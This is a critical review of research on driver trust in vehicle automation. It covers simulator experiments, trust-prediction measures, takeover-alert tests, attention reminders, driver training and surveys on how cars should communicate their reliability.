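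Part of the loss may have come from drivers testing the automation, since they had to use it to learn how good it was and lost points when it was bad. A later analysis of the same drives found that people with unreliable automation lost many points while using it in roughly the first four minutes. A capability display could have prevented some of this loss by showing from the start that the automation was poor.

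The ranking also shows that knowing automation is unreliable isn't enough to decide what to advise. Drivers scored better with unreliable speed-only automation than by hand, and they used it for 43% of the drive. Advising everyone to switch off unreliable automation might have lowered their scores. The reanalysis suggests that drivers may have preferred the speed-only type because it made fewer serious mistakes, or because steering by hand kept them busy enough to want help with the speed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

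### The drivers who switched most often

High scorers switched the automation on and off significantly more often than low scorers in three of the four conditions, and used it for shorter periods. This evidence is far too weak to support advice such as "use the automation briefly and check it often".

The three high scorers scored above 400 in all five drives, and the two low scorers scored below 300 in all five. There are ten ways to split five people into a group of three and a group of two, so even if switching had nothing to do with skill, all three high scorers would switch more than both low scorers one time in ten. The reported p-values run from 0.001 to 0.02, but they rely on assumptions about the spread of the data that cannot be checked with five people.

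*Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making during Driving Simulation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar pattern. The two best drivers used the automation briefly and consistently, while the two worst stayed in one mode for long periods. This adds little evidence, because it appears to come from the same drives. The researchers also chose these drivers because they were extremes, to make any difference as large as possible.

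The direction of cause is also unclear. The reanalysis suggests that the two low scorers relied on the automation inappropriately, since they left the unreliable full version on for 55% of the drive. But both also scored badly in the manual drive. Under the expected-cost rule, someone who drives badly by hand should accept worse automation, so 55% may have been a reasonable choice for them. They also used speed-only automation, including the unreliable version, less than anyone else, which over-reliance alone doesn't explain.

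### Four kinds of driver

People who differ this much may need different advice. The experiment had 24 participants aged 18 to 65, and Neubauer and colleagues analysed the 19 with complete data. They used a clustering program, which sorted these drivers into four groups based on their ages and their answers to questionnaires on personality, uncertainty, trust, stress and workload.

| Drivers | How they stood out | Response to automation | Neubauer and colleagues' judgement |
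|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Oldest, outgoing, keen on change | More trust in good automation, less put off by bad | Prone to trust it too much |
| 6 | Most emotional about uncertainty | More stress with any automation | Trusted it too little |
| 3 | Agreeable, not very conscientious | Less stress with automation | Best calibrated |
| 4 | Youngest and most neurotic | Bad automation reduced their trust | Biased against automation |

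The first and last groups committed more driving violations than the other two. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that some people may not need measures to correct their trust, such as a change to the display, and that different groups may need different measures. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test any such measure.

The same groups may not appear in a new sample. The clustering used more than ten measures on only 19 people, and one group has only three members. The group descriptions are also flexible enough to fit almost any result. Neubauer and colleagues expected the third group to prefer predictable behaviour despite its extremely low score for "cognitive uncertainty", and they expected the same of the fourth group because its score was the highest.

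Neubauer and colleagues also filmed drivers' faces and used software to estimate their emotions. The first group showed more anger and fear when driving by hand than when the automation drove. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of too much trust in the automation, but it might just mean that driving by hand in gusts of wind is stressful. Facial expressions were not consistently related to performance across drivers, so a controller that used a camera to predict mistakes would have to learn what each driver's face usually looks like.

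### Turning the records into a predictor

The Arizona State group also tried to calculate trust from what drivers did, without asking them. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) proposes a measure called relative risk, which compares failures with the automation on and failures under manual control. If the ratio is above 1, the driver should be wary of using the automation. In its general form, each side is a failure rate. For the Army data, the review suggests a version that counts only penalties, and an analysis the year before had used this formula:

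relative risk = points lost with automation on ÷ (points lost with automation off + 1)

This version is seriously flawed as a basis for advice because it compares the total points lost in each mode. Suppose a driver has the automation on for nine of 12 minutes and loses four points a minute in either mode. The driver loses 36 points with the automation on and 12 with it off, so the relative risk is 36 ÷ 13, or about 2.8. A controller that followed this ratio would warn against the automation because the driver had used it more, even though the two modes were equally good. Dividing each total by the time spent in that mode would remove most of the problem.

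The review then multiplies three quantities to estimate trust over the medium term:

trust = average relative risk × reliance × share of lost points that were lost with automation on

The formula gives a high trust score to a driver who keeps using automation that performs badly, presumably because only a trusting person would do so. But a driver who leaves flawless automation on for the whole journey scores zero, because they lose no points while it is on. The review presents the formula as an example and acknowledges that the model does not yet properly account for the surroundings. The formula is better understood as a rough index of over-reliance than as a measure of trust in Lee and See's sense.

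Bustamante Orellana and Kang (2023) combined performance, risk and reliance into trust measures, using weighted sums with the weights that gave the best predictions. They used these measures in a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether the 16 drivers would use the automation. Adding the trust measures made the predictions significantly more accurate, and the measure covering the shortest timescale mattered most.

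That result may be less impressive than it sounds. In the 2023 review, the short-term measure of reliance equals 1 whenever the automation is on. If Bustamante Orellana and Kang used the same definition, their program had information that nearly reveals what it was supposed to predict. As with Jeevanandam and Jain's model, high accuracy could also come mostly from the long stretches when drivers don't switch the automation on or off. Drnec and colleagues wanted to predict the switches, so a useful test would report how many of them the program predicted, how far ahead, and how many false predictions it made.

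### The controller that tried to change drivers' choices

In 2017, the Army team reported a second experiment in the same kind of moving simulator. This time, a predictor based on behaviour and physiology was part of the team's "consequence-based control system". The name suggests that the controller compared the likely results of the driver's predicted choice and the alternative, and stepped in if the predicted choice was worse. The team reported that it could predict particular choices about automation and influence people towards better ones in real time.

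This result appears more relevant than those from the other controllers because the Army controller acted on drivers' decisions about whether to use the automation, while they were making them. Akash and colleagues changed explanations in a search task, and Sheng and colleagues changed the route.

The published abstract does not show how much the controller helped. It omits the number of drivers, the effect size, and any figures for reliance, the time drivers took to switch, or their scores. It also does not describe how the controller influenced drivers, which could have been through a graded signal, an on-off warning, a spoken recommendation, or something other than advice, such as a change in how the controls worked. The abstract mentions no comparison between graded and on-off advice, so it does not support either.

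False predictions would matter a great deal in such a system. Suppose a driver switches 20 times in a 12-minute (720-second) drive. The predictor catches 18 of the switches but also gives a false prediction in 5% of the other 700 seconds. That makes 35 false predictions, or about two for every correct one. The controller can eliminate many of the messages by sending none when the predicted choice would be a good one. But some of the remaining messages would advise drivers against switches they had no intention of making, and drivers might soon start ignoring the advice.

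The reanalyses from 2020 to 2023 all concern drives without advice, so they add to what is known about when people use automation but don't show how a car's advice changes that use. The programme therefore supports a fairly strong claim that drivers adjust their reliance to the automation's quality within about a minute if they can see its errors. On advice, it supports only the weak claim that a controller influenced some choices in a simulator.

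Any message about the automation could make people think harder about whether to use it. To test whether the predictor itself helps, researchers could give a second group the same messages, but at the moments the controller had chosen for another driver. If everyone drove the same circuit, many of these messages would still arrive at sensible places, such as just before a difficult bend. Any remaining advantage for the first group would come from timing the messages to the individual driver. If that advantage were small, a map and a capability display could provide most of the benefit without sensors on the driver's skin.

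## Evidence from test tracks, public roads and drivers' own accounts

The Army's drivers lost points when they made mistakes. Drivers in a real car risk more, and they can also feel the car start to wander. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports three NHTSA-funded experiments that tested alerts in prototype cars on closed tracks. Researchers drove other cars around the participants at motorway speeds, and an experimenter rode with each participant.

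### Alerts and reminders in prototype cars

In the first experiment, 25 people each spent 90 minutes in a Level 2 car, doing tasks such as sending emails on a tablet. The car signalled them 18 times to take over, using a light that was yellow, red, or first yellow and then red. The seat also vibrated for half of the signals.

The second experiment tested attention reminders on 56 people in another Level 2 car, over three one-hour sessions. One group received a reminder after looking away from the road for two seconds, another after seven seconds, and the third group received none. In two of the sessions, the experimenter made the car drift out of its lane, once with an alert and once without. The third experiment simulated a Level 3 car.

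| Situation | Signal | Average time to regain control |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, no hazard | Light and vibrating seat | 1.3 s |
| Level 2, no hazard | Light only | 4.8 s |
| Level 2, lane drift (first experiment) | Light and vibrating seat | 1.2 s |
| Level 2, lane drift (second experiment) | Light and vibrating seat | 2.4 s |
| Level 2, lane drift (second experiment) | None | 4.4 s |
| Level 3, no hazard | Red alert | 2.3 s |
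| Level 3, box on the road | Red alert | 2.1 s |
| Level 3, no hazard | Staged alert | 17.0 s |

Time is measured from the start of the signal, or from the start of the drift if there was no signal. Drivers mostly regained control of the Level 2 cars by grabbing the wheel. In the Level 3 car, they usually pressed the brake after a red alert and an off button after a staged alert.

Adding vibration helped, which agrees with the simulator results on sound. Without vibration, drivers took 2.9 seconds to respond to a red light and 6.3 seconds to respond to a yellow one, which some missed completely. With vibration, they responded as quickly to yellow as to red. So drivers were probably slow to respond to the yellow light alone because they didn't notice it, rather than because they thought it could wait. Both colours were requests to take over, so the experiment can't show whether drivers would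 respond more mildly to milder advice.

The 4.4-second figure for silent lane drifts is too favorable because it excludes the drivers who did not act. In 23 of 49 silent drifts, the experimenter had to tell the driver to take over. With an alert, this happened in 1 of 54 drifts. However, the alert came as soon as the drift began, which a real car could manage only if it detected its own error immediately.

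Reminders got drivers to watch the road more. The two-second group was the most attentive over the whole experiment, although its members did not look at the road more after a reminder than before it. The seven-second group did, but its reminders always followed seven seconds of inattention, so part of that increase would probably have happened without them. Drivers also became slower to respond, from an average of 2.4 seconds in the first hour to 3.0 in the third. Nobody had told them what triggered the reminders, which looked just like the lane-drift alert, so some may have looked up only to find out what was wrong.

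### Why 17 seconds was not a slow response

In the Level 3 experiment, 25 people could use a tablet as they pleased and received one alert in each half-hour session. Two were red alerts that told them to turn the automation off immediately, while the car began to brake. One of the two came ten seconds before the car would have reached a box on the road. The remaining alert had four stages:

1. For 20 seconds, a message to prepare for manual control, with a tone at the start and a countdown.
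2. For 10 seconds, a spoken request to turn the automation off.
3. For 10 seconds, an orange instruction to turn it off now, with a repeated tone.
4. For 10 seconds, the same instruction in red, with a more urgent tone and braking.

Drivers took 17.0 seconds to regain control after the staged alert began, compared with 2.3 seconds after a red alert with no hazard. But the first stage was only an instruction to prepare. On average, drivers regained control three seconds before the first request to do so, and all of them had control before the third stage.

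The comparison reverses when both groups are timed from the red alert. In the staged version, the red alert would have appeared after 40 seconds, and the average driver was in control 23 seconds before that. Drivers who received only the red alert were in control about two seconds after it appeared. If the red alert marks the same point on the road in both designs, drivers with the staged version took over about 25 seconds earlier.

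Blanco and colleagues also think that drivers were following the instructions. They add that participants had seen a video of all four stages and may have felt no urgency. Some drivers on the track used the whole countdown and waited for the second stage. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues likewise suggest in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, a 2017 simulator study, that the countdown may explain part of the delay.

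The extra time could be valuable because drivers may not drive normally as soon as they take the wheel. Schwarz and colleagues had 20 people take over from a simulated Level 3 car and found that driving returned to normal 15 to 25 seconds after the physical takeover. That estimate may be too high, because they calculated some steering and gaze measures over running windows of 15 or 17 seconds, which still include the takeover long after the driver has settled. However, an earlier study they cite reported up to 40 seconds.

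None of this shows that a staged alert improves driving, because the alert never came with a hazard to avoid. The first three stages take 40 seconds, so the design suits only problems the car can predict.

After each takeover, drivers switched the automation back on. They then let go of the controls after 1.4 seconds if the alert had been staged, 1.8 seconds if it had been red, and 2.7 seconds if there had been a box on the road. Their trust ratings stayed high throughout, but the longer delay after the box suggests that it had made them more careful, which researchers could not have learned from the ratings alone.

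### What production cars show

Production cars mostly show their drivers whether the automation is on. For the road test in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rented a car in which a steering-wheel symbol turned green when lane keeping was active. (This is not the Zhang team that studied manoeuvre advice.) General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, has a light bar on the steering wheel that is green while the system steers, flashes green when the driver has looked away for too long, and flashes red when the driver must take over.

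The levels of that light bar show how urgently the driver needs to act, not how well the automation is performing. An attentive driver would see the same steady green on a clear motorway and in roadworks that the system could barely handle. Graded advice on who should drive seems not to have been used outside the laboratory.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires a takeover request to escalate within four seconds and to include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting at least ten seconds after the request. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires escalating warnings to drivers who stop paying attention. Neither regulation requires a capability display or a control recommendation.

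In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated systems and gave no credit for showing drivers how close the automation was to its limits. It scored features such as driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures, and rated 11 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

NHTSA's voluntary guidance for designers, *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018), treats displaying the automation's mode and status as a separate task from communicating a transfer of control. It also warns that switching often between automated and manual control can sometimes make people perform worse. Designers of a car that recommends who should be in control would have to take this into account. If the software rated the driver and the automation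 about equally, small changes in its estimate could flip the advice back and forth, and a driver who always followed it might do worse than one who ignored it.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason not to display the automation's reliability. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* that displaying it draws attention to the automation's limits, which could put the first company to do so at a disadvantage.

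For now, drivers have to learn most of those limits from the manual. Zhang, Guo and colleagues reviewed the manuals of 12 carmakers and found several names for the same feature. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, was also called Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Distronic Plus and Smart Cruise Control. The manuals often named conditions such as heavy fog, but gave limited guidance on what to do in them.

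### Attention reminders on public roads

Drivers on the test track became slower to respond to reminders over three hours, and owners have months to get used to them. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot system before and drove a Tesla for a month. They received more than 3,800 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or roughly one every three miles, and usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds. About half of the warnings came while they had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to register. With experience, drivers let fewer warnings escalate, but they were more often busy with something else when the first one came.

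The drivers had learned to comply with the reminder, which is a different skill from supervising the car. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would mistake this compliance for increasing attentiveness.

Road studies like this have real traffic and enough time for habits to form, but they provide little evidence about display design. Every driver had the same reminders, so nobody can tell how they would have behaved with different ones. Comparing owners of different makes would not isolate the effect of the display, because a Tesla and a Cadillac also differ in their automation, sensors and buyers. Researchers would have to randomly assign different displays to otherwise identical cars, which a manufacturer could do with a software update. Road evidence on takeover requests is even harder to collect, because few cars on sale have Level 3 automation.

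### Training drivers instead

Drivers who know the automation's limits might not need a display to point them out. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this with 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Each group trained for 30 minutes. One read extracts from owners' manuals, another studied a summary with pictures on a tablet, and a third practised in a simulator with eight situations that the systems handle badly, including faded lane markings and a lane closed by cones.

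Everyone took a quiz before the training, immediately afterwards, and again within about a week. The third quiz followed a real drive of 30 to 40 minutes, mostly on motorways. The table gives the statistical model's estimates of multiple-choice scores for a middle-aged woman.

| Training | Before | Straight after | After the road drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 17% | 66% | 63% |
| Tablet summary | 16% | 83% | 76% |
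| Simulator | 24% | 64% | 66% |

All three groups learned a lot. The tablet group improved more than the manual group straight after training, but only just significantly (p = 0.048). Its lead after the road drive could easily be due to chance, and it had no significant lead on the true-or-false questions.

On the road, the tablet group switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer and better-informed use, but the number of activations does not measure how much drivers relied on the systems. The model estimates that, at the start of the drive, each lane-keeping activation lasted about 83 seconds in the manual group and about 59 seconds in the tablet group. That difference is not significant, but if it is real, 40% more activations would add up to almost the same total time. The tablet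 group may have been switching the system off before difficult stretches and on again afterwards, as drivers should in the roadworks, or they may have been trying out the buttons. Zhang and colleagues did not record whether drivers switched at the right moments.

The evidence that training made drivers more aware of when to take control comes from the quiz. The drive included no staged failure, an experimenter sat in the car to answer questions, and there was no untrained group. Even the group that read the manual was probably better prepared than most owners, since few spend half an hour reading about two features.

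Other studies that Zhang and colleagues cite are less encouraging. Noble and colleagues (2019) found that training with manuals or multimedia changed drivers' behaviour very little. In a study by Singer and colleagues (2024), training that emphasised what the system could do made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) found that drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter.

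That last finding is a good reason to combine training with a display. Training can explain why the car handles yellow lines poorly, which a bar can't do. But drivers may not encounter yellow lines until a year later, when a falling bar could remind them of the lesson. No study described here has compared training alone, a display alone and both together.

### What drivers say about advice

Hardly any drivers have received real-time advice on whether they or the car should drive, so evidence of drivers' opinions comes from related systems. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons in Cooperation*, interviewed 16 people, with an average age of 24, after they had driven a simulated car that advised them on speed to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. A red line on the speedometer marked the recommended speed, with a green band around it, and the speed reading turned green when the driver's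 speed was within the band. Each person tried nine versions, which held each recommendation for 5, 7 or 10 seconds.

All 16 drivers ignored advice they thought was dangerously fast, as instructed. Half said they would ignore the advice in some form because they no longer trusted it. Some made up their own rules. One driver ignored every recommendation above 20 miles per hour, and another checked the gap ahead before agreeing to speed up. Both rules are fixed cutoffs, but only the second driver was checking the advice against the road.

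People preferred advice that changed gradually and left them time to act on it. Average usability scores rose from 47 out of 100 with five-second recommendations to 70 with ten-second ones, and reported workload fell. But even with the ten-second versions, people's average willingness to use the system on a motorway was 2.8 out of 5, slightly below neutral. Drivers would probably find a control recommendation that changed every five seconds at least as tiresome.

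Drivers' opinions of the advice did not always match how well they used it. They enjoyed turning the number green, and some treated it as a game, but one admitted to watching the road less while doing so. Nine of the 16 found the speedometer display distracting. Drivers also disliked recommendations to drive slowly, because a gap opened in front of them and they felt they were holding everyone up. The interviews did not address whether following that advice helped traffic. Good advice about automation could be unpopular for a similar reason, because telling someone to take the wheel while the car still seems to be driving well will often look like a mistake.

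### Wanting a reliability display and being able to read one

Faltaous and colleagues asked 20 people about a capability display they had used in a simulator. A strip of lights above a tablet shifted between red and green every second to show the automation's reliability. The automated car overtook slower traffic while participants did sums and memorised letters. Sometimes the automation failed to detect an oncoming car or waited for one that was not there. Participants could intervene with the pedals.

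All 20 participants said that cars should communicate their reliability. But 14 found the shades hard to tell apart and used the continuous colour strip as a three-level alarm, with red meaning take over, yellow meaning pay attention and green meaning all is well. The problem may be with colour rather than with scales in general, since people can judge the length of a bar more finely than a shade of orange. However, the busy drivers in Iowa also gained little from a bar until it came with a chime.

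Participants wanted sound or vibration for takeover requests, but preferred a visual signal for continuous information because it was less annoying on a long journey. One participant did not want too much continuous information, "otherwise I will not trust the car at all".

These answers do not show that the strip helped anyone. For most of the experiment, the car was right 70% of the time whether the strip was in its red or its green range. Eighteen participants correctly said that the car performed no differently, yet participants also reported trusting it more when the strip was reddish, which is the opposite of what a capability display should achieve. Perhaps the car seemed more honest when the strip indicated doubt, but drivers would be wrong to rely on it more for that reason.

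### A survey of how cars should communicate

Hasan and some of the same colleagues also surveyed a larger group about the form a warning should take (Hasan, McPherson and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Dashboard*). They recruited 147 people online and analysed the answers of 144. Participants watched simulated driving videos in which, for example, the car was about to hit a pedestrian or failed to move off at a green light, and then chose their three favourites from ten kinds of signal.

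Participants favoured repeated sounds and vibration for dangerous situations, and a single beep or a spoken message for minor ones. Text, images and steady icons on the dashboard were the least popular in every situation, although many cars use them. Participants could not choose combinations, so they might have accepted an icon that came with a beep. They were also judging moments that called for a prompt response, and getting one is not the main purpose of a capability display.

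The survey also found that preferences change when a driver is distracted, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants saw each video twice, first edited to imitate drowsiness or a narrow focus and then unedited. Their two sets of rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But people seldom rank ten options the same way twice, and the survey did not measure how much their rankings would have differed if they had seen the same video both times. The order of viewing may also have affected the rankings, because the edited version always came first.

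More than 80% of respondents agreed that they would feel safer driving a car that adapted its signals to their state, but they were judging a written description and had never used such a car. Such a system would probably need to record drivers, and over 60% were uncomfortable with audio recording and 67% with video. Any controller that monitors the driver's face to decide when to give advice would face the same objection.

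### Feeling in control while reacting late

Drivers' accounts could still be useful if the people who felt in control were the ones who intervened well. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* with 24 people aged 23 to 36. In a virtual-reality simulator of a Level 2 car, participants repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a country road. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them unless the participant steered away. Participants could not brake, but they knew that the automation might fail.

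Participants drove with two kinds of steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation both pushed on the wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation let go when the driver pushed hard enough, and resumed steering about a second after the driver stopped pushing. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they felt they had sufficient control.

People who reacted more slowly gave higher ratings for feeling in control (p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Complacency could explain this, but shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings than the other kind of steering, which doesn't fit that explanation. George and colleagues suggest that a late correction has to be larger, and that a large correction may feel more like being in charge than a small early one.

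The result needs to be replicated because it is one of 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour that the researchers tested. At the usual significance threshold, 15 tests would produce at least one false positive about half the time even if none of the relationships were real. Even so, these data suggest that designers would learn little about whether drivers had reacted in time by asking them whether they felt in control.

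Only one relationship came out as predicted. When drivers and the automation pushed against each other less, drivers felt more strongly that the car understood their intentions (p = 0.001). Yet the car followed a prerecorded path and had no model of the driver. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make people feel understood. Drivers could likewise approve of an advisory display because it has a smooth bar and a polite voice, whether or not its advice is good.
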